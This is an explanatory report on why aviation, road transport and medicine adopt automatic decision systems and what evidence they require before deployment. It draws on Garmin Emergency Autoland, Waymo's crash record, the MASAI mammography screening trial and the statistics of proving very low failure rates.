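# Why safety-critical industries want automatic decision systems and require mastery of them before deployment

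## Automatic decisions, dangerous functions and what mastery means

An automatic decision system is a machine that selects an action or a recommendation from its inputs without a person making each choice. Examples include autopilots, emergency brakes in cars, train controllers and some medical screening devices. Aviation, road transport, rail, medicine and nuclear power want more of these machines because the newer ones do some tasks better than people or older software, and a few tasks that neither could do. Before putting a machine in charge of a function that can kill people, these industries ask for evidence beyond good performance so far. They want to know that engineers understand the machine's behaviour and can keep it within limits, and that a person can step in or the machine can fall back to a safe state.

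### Automatic, autonomous, learned

People often confuse three properties of such machines. A system is *automatic* if it acts without a person making each decision. It is *autonomous* if no person supervises it either. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines an autonomous system as one that can decide or act "without human supervision or control". A system, or a part of one, is *learned* if its behaviour came from training on data rather than from instructions engineers wrote. The learned part is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function with numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the examples.

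These properties occur in most combinations. Airliners have been able to land automatically since the late 1960s, but only with pilots supervising and expensive radio equipment on the ground to guide them (*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, 2023). Driverless metros have run without machine learning since the 1980s, according to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway SNCF and other firms. The landing aid in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) uses machine learning only to find the runway in a camera image. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) reports that a medical device regulators approved in 2018 used machine learning to make screening decisions by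 itself.

### A programmed system with full authority

Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells Emergency Autoland for light aircraft and small business jets, for use when the pilot can no longer fly. The pilot or a passenger can start it by pressing a button. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's notice *Emergency Autoland Overview*, it can also start by itself after erratic flying or an automatic emergency descent, if the pilot does not respond to a check.

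From then on the machine makes every decision. It picks an airport, flies there around terrain and bad weather, announces itself on the radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. Franklin (2021), in *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), writes that the factors in choosing an airport include runway length and width, distance, fuel range, terrain and weather. The candidates are mostly airports within 200 nautical miles with a published satellite-guided approach. A pilot who recovers can take back control at any time.

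Few civil machines have more authority than Garmin Autoland, yet everything published about its design suggests that it is a conventional program. In an interview for Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, Garmin's engineers described algorithms that give different weights to factors such as the weather en route and at the airport, with decision trees that run before the system activates. The system chooses an airport in about three-tenths of a second. The Air Current, an aviation news service, calls it deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same behaviour.

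Because people wrote down how the system should behave, others can list what it does not do. According to the FAA, it does not check notices of closed runways, avoid other traffic, change its route on a controller's instruction or detect people and equipment on the runway. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not attempt to land until the signal returns. It also cannot go around, the pilot's term for breaking off a bad approach and trying again.

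Garmin began test flights in 2014 and won its first certification in 2020, after a long flight-test campaign and an analysis of how the system could fail. *Garmin to receive Collier award on Nov. 4 for its Autoland innovation*, in Aerospace America, reports that some of its test pilots had by then tried the system more than 300 times. Garmin could check the system against a definite, written description of its behaviour, but the approval also depended on how reliable regulators required it to be. Airliner systems that land in very low visibility need double or triple redundancy in autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, and the safety target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that an emergency-only system could meet a lower standard of reliability, and the FAA and EASA generally agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would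 tell The Air Current which requirements the regulators had relaxed.

The first start-to-finish use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, according to Garmin's confirmation in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The system engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed there while broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that also reported the activation and said the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control.

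The pilots, however, were conscious and had put on their oxygen masks at once. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they left the system engaged because they faced cloud, mountains, icing and an unexplained loss of pressure, and they stood ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight, so this account comes only from the company.

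Their decision took the flight outside the situation that the approval assumed. The FAA-approved flight manual supplement for the B200 allows crews to use the system only in emergencies that result from pilot incapacitation. King Air Magazine describes it as a tool for other emergencies too, which is hard to reconcile with that wording. The operator cites the captain's authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires, and the FAA said it was investigating. Strictly speaking, the flight was also no longer autonomous, because two professionals were supervising a machine that Garmin had built to work when nobody could help. Whether a machine is autonomous therefore depends on how it is used, which can change even if the software does not.

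### The vocabulary of safety

A function is *safety-critical* if its failure can kill or seriously injure people or cause severe damage. In a car plant, a camera that checks body welds performs a safety-critical function, but a program that analyses showroom data for marketing does not. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an aircraft lined up with a closed runway. *Risk* combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so it depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard. A fault that would kill everyone aboard in one out of ten thousand automatic landings poses far more risk on an aircraft that lands itself daily than on one that may never use its automatic landing system.

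Delseny and colleagues use *failure* in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that a system no longer performs its intended function, as when the brakes do not come on after touchdown. A system can therefore do harm without failing. If Emergency Autoland landed an aircraft on a runway that had closed for repairs that morning, it would have done exactly what its engineers specified. The car industry encountered this problem between 2016 and 2018, while revising ISO 26262, its safety standard for vehicle electronics. That standard dealt with failures, so a working group had to write another, ISO PAS 21448, for functions that work as designed but are still unsafe in some conditions.

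*Assurance* is justified confidence, based on recorded evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Garmin's tests and analyses gave assurance for a flight with an incapacitated pilot. They gave less for a flight with two alert pilots, who found they could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing. An *assurance level* specifies how rigorously engineers must work on a component, based on how bad its failure could be. In aviation, software whose failure could destroy an airliner falls under development assurance level (DAL) A, the strictest, and software with no effect on safety falls under level E. The comparable scales are called ASIL for cars and SIL for general industry.

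*Certification* is a formal finding, by an authority or another responsible body, that a product meets its safety requirements. In 2020, for example, the FAA certified three aircraft types with Emergency Autoland. The legal routes to certification differ a good deal between industries. An *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as weather, speed, place and traffic. In June 2020, UNECE, a United Nations commission that sets vehicle rules, adopted its first regulation on automated lane keeping. The regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

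Regulators and engineers also grade systems by how much they leave for a person to do. The table compares the scale that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities with the driving automation levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body.

| Level | EASA: AI in aviation | SAE: driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No automation |
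| 1 | Supports a person's information-gathering, analysis or decisions | Assists with steering or speed; the driver stays responsible |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Assists with steering and speed together; the driver stays responsible |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | Drives in stated circumstances; the driver must take over within a set time when the system requires it |
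| 4 | (none) | Drives without a monitoring driver in a specific use case |
| 5 | (none) | Drives without a monitoring driver in all use cases |

The car levels and EASA's levels do not correspond. A Level 3 car still needs a driver ready to take over, whereas at EASA's Level 3 the human user may be remote or absent. EASA first covered that level in the latest draft of its guidance, released for comment in June 2026. On both scales, the level depends on how work is divided between person and machine, regardless of whether engineers programmed the behaviour or training produced it. A system at a low level can still be dangerous. Automatic emergency braking assists a driver who remains fully responsible, but Delseny and colleagues treat its false alarms and missed detections as a very strong concern.

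### What mastery consists of

Safety-critical industries require *mastery* of an automatic system before they let it perform a dangerous function. Mastery here means that engineers know what the system will do, know the limits of that knowledge, and can keep the system within those limits. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

Knowing what a system will do takes more than watching it. For a programmed system, engineers rely largely on a written specification and on checks that the program meets it. Learned components make this harder. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, states that the specification for such a component "is a set of training examples".

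Engineers can know a great deal about a system's behaviour without knowing where their knowledge stops. The National Academies describe a diagnostic system that receives an X-ray showing a disease absent from its training. The system needs to recognise that the image lies outside its competence, and even an excellent record on familiar diseases is no evidence that it can. ISO PAS 21448 makes the same distinction for cars, classifying driving situations as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown. The unsafe situations that nobody has thought of are the hardest to deal with, because engineers cannot put them on a list of tests.

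Keeping a system inside its boundary requires a mechanism or a person with the power to act. In the camera-based landing aid, a health monitor, a comparison with other navigation sources and the aircraft's own management systems check the network's output before it can affect the controls. Emergency Autoland was meant only for pilot incapacitation, and everyone involved could state that boundary. Its safeguards were a check for a responsive pilot and a sentence in the manual, but on 20 December the system still operated outside the boundary, with a conscious crew on board.

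Good results alone establish none of this, because they cover only the cases that someone tried. The best image classifier that the National Academies cite labels 97.0 percent of a standard set of pictures correctly, but that figure doesn't show which kinds of picture it gets wrong, or how it would treat a kind that the set lacked. The committee found that current learned components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, so they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. A longer run of successes doesn't show where a system's competence ends either, if every case was well within it.

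The December landing illustrates the point about boundaries. The outcome could hardly have been better, but the flight was outside the approved use, and someone who saw only the touchdown could not have known that. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, found no other recorded real-world activation by October 2026. A system that failed in nine emergencies out of ten would still have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in its first, so confidence in Emergency Autoland has to rest mainly on what Garmin specified, analysed and tested beforehand.

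Performance still matters, and Garmin based its case for a lower standard on it. Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that once an aircraft loses its crew, "the chances of a successful outcome of the flight are really quite low". A machine can improve on those odds even if it is far less reliable than an airliner's equipment. With two healthy pilots on board, the argument for accepting less reliability no longer holds as it stands. It is fairly easy to justify handing over a dangerous decision for better performance when the pilot is unconscious, but competent people already perform most of the functions that these industries would like to automate.

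## What better performance offers these industries

Industries that already employ competent people look to automatic systems for four main reasons. They hope to have fewer accidents, to automate tasks that no hand-written program could manage (especially those that depend on sight), to get more work from a limited staff, and to use cheaper or smaller equipment. The evidence is much stronger for some of these benefits than for others, and a good deal of it comes from driverless taxis and breast cancer screening.

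### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a driverless taxi service. According to Waymo's published safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 percent fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. These figures include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

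Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, requires from every operator of automated cars. Waymo supplies its own mileage. For human drivers, the analysts take crash counts from state police records and mileage from state traffic estimates. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways because Waymo's cars have driven few miles on them. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile.

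The analysts count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A driverless fleet usually has only one of its cars in any collision, so comparing its record with human crashes per mile would make it look almost twice as bad as it is. The analysts also raise the human injury crash rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would fall to roughly 75 percent. They make no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

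Waymo shows its 95 percent confidence intervals in charts, and its published rates allow a rough check of them. Its cars had three crashes with serious injury or death, where the human benchmark predicts about 58. Allowing for chance, that count is consistent with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 percent. The cars had about 180 crashes with any injury, against an expected 1,020, which gives a range of about 79 to 85 percent. These ranges account only for chance in Waymo's count, and an error in the benchmark would shift them. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes alone.

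The reduction also varies a good deal by type of crash. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes in which someone was injured.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
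| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the injury crashes avoided were at intersections. Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement, probably because careful driving can do little about the driver behind. The method and crash types come from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper covering 56.7 million miles.

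The running figures do not account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. A newer study, accepted by the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, matches human crash rates by place, weekday and hour. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints the company's summary of it. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have been, or about 2.8 fewer per million miles, close to the 3.1 that the running figures imply. More than half of the avoided crashes fell between 8 pm and 4 am. Waymo drives proportionally four times as many overnight miles as the average person, and drunk and tired drivers raise the human crash rate in those hours, so a good part of the benefit comes from replacing people when they drive worst.

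### What outsiders found

Waymo built the benchmark, supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports, so outside checks matter. The most thorough is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* first had to account for a mismatch in what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, and people do not call the police about that. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

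The researchers therefore read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to costly sensors. They concluded that 22 percent of the 736 crashes across all operators between 2021 and 2024 would or might have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59 to 75 percent. The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81 percent reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

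IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures measure different kinds of crash, and they are hard to interpret without their benchmarks. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy districts where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure.

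The IIHS study's method is independent, but it took Waymo's mileage from a Waymo paper, because nobody else has that data, and relied on crash accounts that the operators wrote. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a single-author preprint, Jang (2026) had a language model classify the same kind of accounts and checked the results against separate data fields in the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. Jang attributes this to how the operators described the crashes. Jang's criteria also classed 26.8 percent of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 percent in the IIHS study. If that difference held for Waymo's driverless cars, the 68 percent reduction would shrink to about 60 percent.

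Jang's own comparison does not need mileage because it compares only the types of crash that occurred. Turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, which agrees with Waymo's table. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were the struck one (95 percent interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of one for human drivers. This result is based on recorded points of contact, so biased accounts of the crashes do not explain it.

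A driverless car can also travel with nobody inside to be hurt. Jang found no passenger in 52 percent of driverless crashes. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28 percent of those with driverless cars injured someone, against 66 percent of those with human-driven cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised their share to 44 percent and removed about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Since crashes that set off airbags fell as much as crashes that injured someone, empty cars probably account for only a modest part of the reduction in injury crashes.

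Critics also question which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Streetsblog NYC calls the average driver far too low a bar, and CleanTechnica would prefer a comparison with recent cars that have good driver assistance. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a similar comparison over 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90 percent fewer than models from 2018 to 2021, so having newer cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

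Waymo's record is good evidence that its own cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on the streets where it operates, though the size of the advantage is less certain than the percentages suggest. The record does not show how safe driverless cars are in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco with human ride-hailing and found a higher crash rate for Cruise, then Waymo's main rival there, than for Waymo.

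### Tasks that nobody could program

Engineers could hardly have built a driverless taxi from written rules alone. A camera image consists of millions of brightness values, and an image of a pedestrian with an umbrella at dusk shares almost none of them with an image of a child in sunlight. People recognise both but cannot state the rule they use, so programmers cannot write it into software. Training a system on examples avoids this problem because engineers only need to label them.

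An automatic system's ability to see largely determines where it can be used. Driverless metros do not need machine learning because they run on tracks closed to other traffic. Garmin's Emergency Autoland can find a runway but cannot detect a lorry standing on it. The National Academies committee says machine learning is already indispensable to the car industry and now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks. Waymo's cars, which have to see their surroundings, recorded 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. The comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to learned vision, because the cars also keep to the speed limit and eliminate drunk driving.

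### The MASAI screening trial

Medicine allows cleaner experiments because researchers can assign patients at random. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this double reading with letting software decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

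Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, gives the final groups, after 19 exclusions, as 53,043 women with AI and 52,872 without. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara, version 1.7.0. The software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas.

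AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* recounts earlier results in which the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent and 29 percent more cancers were detected, with no increase in false positives. The lower workload works out to about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, so nearly nine in ten women had a single reader.

The trial's main outcome was *interval cancers*, because more detections do not prove better screening. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with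 AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

The trial tested *non-inferiority*, meaning whether the new procedure was worse by no more than a stated amount, which the researchers had set at 20 percent. The interval ends at 18 percent worse, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the same result as a 12 percent reduction in later diagnoses. The ratio does correspond to 12 percent, but the data are also compatible with no reduction. Gommers and colleagues also report fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), differences they label as descriptive.

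The firmer improvement is in *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5 percent in both groups. These rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet only about 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have turned up at the next round, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused illness, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The trial did not measure deaths. It gives strong evidence that one radiologist with this software can do most of the work of two without missing many more cancers, and promising but weaker evidence that women do better.

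### More capacity and cheaper equipment

Automatic systems may increase capacity as well as safety. A screening programme that needs 44 percent less reading can invite more women or clear a backlog with the radiologists it has. A metro without drivers can add a train at short notice without finding a driver. In manufacturing, the National Academies committee expects dexterous robots to take over hazardous work and ease shortages of skilled labour. In its summary, the committee also describes a future in which equipment in power grids and other infrastructure learns and improves, but it gives no measured saving. These predictions may prove correct, but they are weaker evidence than a trial with 105,000 participants.

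Replacing bulky equipment or large stored tables with neural networks could make hardware cheaper, though the case for this is mixed. A camera with a trained network might one day let airliners land themselves at airports without the costly radio equipment they now need. In ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers have tried small neural networks in place of tables too large for ordinary aircraft computers.

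Safety measures often offset some of that saving. The National Academies committee suggests adding radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, for situations where camera-based recognition fails. Driverless cars carry sensors so expensive and exposed that a light knock can put a car out of service, which is why the IIHS study excluded repair costs. Anyone who offers a cheap learned component for a dangerous function should therefore state the price of the whole installation, including whatever catches the component's mistakes.

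### How a true figure can mislead a buyer

"Performance" in these cases refers to several different measurements, and a seller can choose a flattering one without saying anything false. Accuracy is the easiest to misuse because it is an average, which can hide failures on rare cases, and those are usually the ones that matter in safety work. In MASAI's AI group, about 420 of 53,043 women had a cancer that was found at screening or diagnosed later. A program that declared every woman healthy would have been right in more than 99 percent of cases and would have missed every cancer.

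The average number of crashes per million miles also gives a buyer little warning of a single crash that could end a programme. In 2018 an Uber automated test car killed a pedestrian, and later a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes and damage public confidence. Every car in a fleet that runs the same software may also repeat the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones.

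A test result may also fail to carry over to real use, as with the image classifier's 97.0 percent on a standard set of pictures. Results from real operation are better evidence, but also limited. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow, its comparison leaves out freeways, and its record combines every software release the company has used without a driver. A snowy city that wants driverless taxis next winter would be relying on newer software in conditions where earlier releases have no record. Hospitals face a milder form of this problem. MASAI tested one version of one product on Swedish women in 2021 and 2022, and a hospital that installs a later version has to assume that the changes did no harm.

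A component's error rate can make a whole system seem more or less safe than it is. The National Academies committee compares the classifier's 97.0 percent with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is somewhat loose, because the first figure is measured per picture and the second usually refers to dangerous failures per hour of operation. A camera that misjudges one frame may correct itself in the next, or a second sensor may catch the error, so a system can be safe even with a mediocre component. But two sensors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand will jointly miss one in a million only if their failures are unrelated. If heavy rain degrades both at once, they could jointly miss far more, and testing each sensor alone would not reveal this.

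Buyers should also ask whether a performance figure describes the machine alone or the machine working with people. In MASAI, radiologists working with software achieved the 80.5 percent sensitivity, so a hospital that dismissed its radiologists could no longer rely on that figure. Waymo's driverless cars can get information from a remote human agent in confusing situations, so the company's record includes that help. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that automated cars with a safety driver on board crashed about as often as people driving normally, which doesn't show how the cars would do alone. Conversely, a machine that scores well alone may do worse with a bored supervisor or better with an attentive one.

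### Adoption before the safety gain is proven

Organisations often adopt a system before anyone has shown that it makes people safer, and they can have sensible reasons. One is that it saves staff time. The MASAI trial needed to show only that AI-supported screening did not miss many more cancers, because the saving in radiologists' time was worth having even if the screening was no better at finding them. ecancer reports that MASAI's researchers see shortages of health professionals as a particular reason to introduce the software. Where a programme cannot hire enough radiologists to have two read each scan, the realistic alternative to one radiologist with AI may be a long wait. Programmes can also see the time saved in the first month's rota, but they must wait two years to count interval cancers.

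Competition also pushes companies to deploy early. Waymo's driverless mileage in Phoenix grew from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, by the company's figures. A rival that waited for statistical proof of its own safety would have no revenue in the meantime, and would struggle to get that proof because the most convincing evidence comes from driving on public roads. Waymo defends early deployment with a study by the research organisation RAND, which modelled different release dates. In the model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The argument depends on the first cars being at least slightly safer, which nobody can show when a company starts.

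US rules do little to make companies show that their automated vehicles perform better once deployed. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule makes them report the miles they drive. Between 2021 and 2024, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 10 crashes that IIHS researchers judged at least possibly reportable to the police. Without its mileage, outsiders can't tell whether that record is good or bad.

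## How rare failure must be and what testing can show

Dividing crashes by miles gives a failure rate, but the rate means little until someone decides how much failure is tolerable. Safety engineers then have to show that a machine stays below that limit. This takes an enormous amount of driving for cars, and companies have now done some of it. Testing an airliner enough to show this would take hundreds of thousands of years.

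### From severity to a number

The worse a failure would be, the rarer engineers must make it. Aviation regulators grade *failure conditions*, the states an aircraft can end up in when one or more things go wrong. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), major failure conditions must be improbable and catastrophic ones extremely improbable. SASSofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains that in European terms, an "extremely remote" condition should not occur in the life of any one aircraft, but may occur a few times across all aircraft of its type. An "extremely improbable" one should never occur in any of them, which means no more than one occurrence per billion flight hours on average.

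The one-in-a-billion limit comes from accident statistics and a guess about how many kinds of failure could be catastrophic. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance that accompanied Europe's former rules for large aeroplanes, airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. The regulators therefore allowed one serious accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours. That allowance had to cover every system on board, so they divided it by the number of failure conditions that could be catastrophic. They assumed there were about a hundred, a figure SASSofia acknowledges is arbitrary, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same arithmetic and adds that EASA plans to apply the limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over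 congested areas.

The limit is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. If there were a hundred failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes.

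In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about one per 3.7 million hours at an average of 25 miles per hour. That is roughly 270 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. The comparison is loose because the road figure counts deaths from every cause, while the airliner figure counts dangerous states of one aircraft, any of which could kill hundreds. People who assess driverless cars use the road figure as their benchmark because it describes the drivers the cars would replace, though nobody chose it as a target.

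Engineers state the limit for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system as a probability of failure each time it is needed, rather than per hour, because it acts only when something else has gone wrong. The same measure would suit Garmin's Emergency Autoland. Besides meeting numerical limits, aircraft engineers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and design the aircraft to survive the failure.

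### How long a test without failures must last

Suppose a machine has the same small chance *p* of failing in every hour. Its chance of getting through one hour is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting through *n* hours in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*pn*). A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out a failure rate of *p* or worse. For 95 percent confidence, the test must be so long that a machine with failure rate *p* would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

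*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* ≈ 3 / *p*

To show a rate of one failure per billion hours, the test must last 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's fleet of 1,000 would need about 900 years of ordinary service. Even then, the result would cover only one of the assumed hundred failure conditions.

The same formula works for miles. In the best-known calculation for cars, RAND's *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 50 percent confidence the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the distance would fall to about 64 million miles.

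Safe cars could easily fail this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without killing anyone. Over that distance, cars as dangerous as human drivers would kill three people on average and have a 5 percent chance of killing nobody. Cars twice as safe would still fail 78 percent of the time. A fleet would have to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers to have an 80 percent chance of passing. After a single death, the distance needed for the same conclusion rises to about 435 million miles.

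Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far cars must drive if they have some crashes. The table gives their figures, all for 95 percent confidence.

| What the driving must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
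| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test distance needed depends heavily on how much safer self-driving cars are than human drivers. Showing a 5 percent lower death rate would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. American roads had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design.

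### Why testing cannot settle the matter for software

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a program is either right or wrong for a given input. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center explained that inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so a fixed flaw causes failures at unpredictable times. If each input has a chance *p* of exposing a flaw and *K* inputs arrive per hour, the chance of a failure within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*).

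Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that receives ten inputs a second and may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. This limit is ten times stricter per hour than the aviation limit. The program could mishandle only about three inputs in a million billion, and a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. Running ten copies at once would cut the wait to about 114,000 years. These computers are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

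Programmers repair a program each time it fails, so its reliability should grow. Some engineers hoped to measure that growth and extrapolate it to very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than a tenth of a percent after programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

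Littlewood and Strigini explain why debugging slows down. Faults that often cause errors show up early, so the ones that remain rarely cause errors, and removing each of them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and ruling this out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

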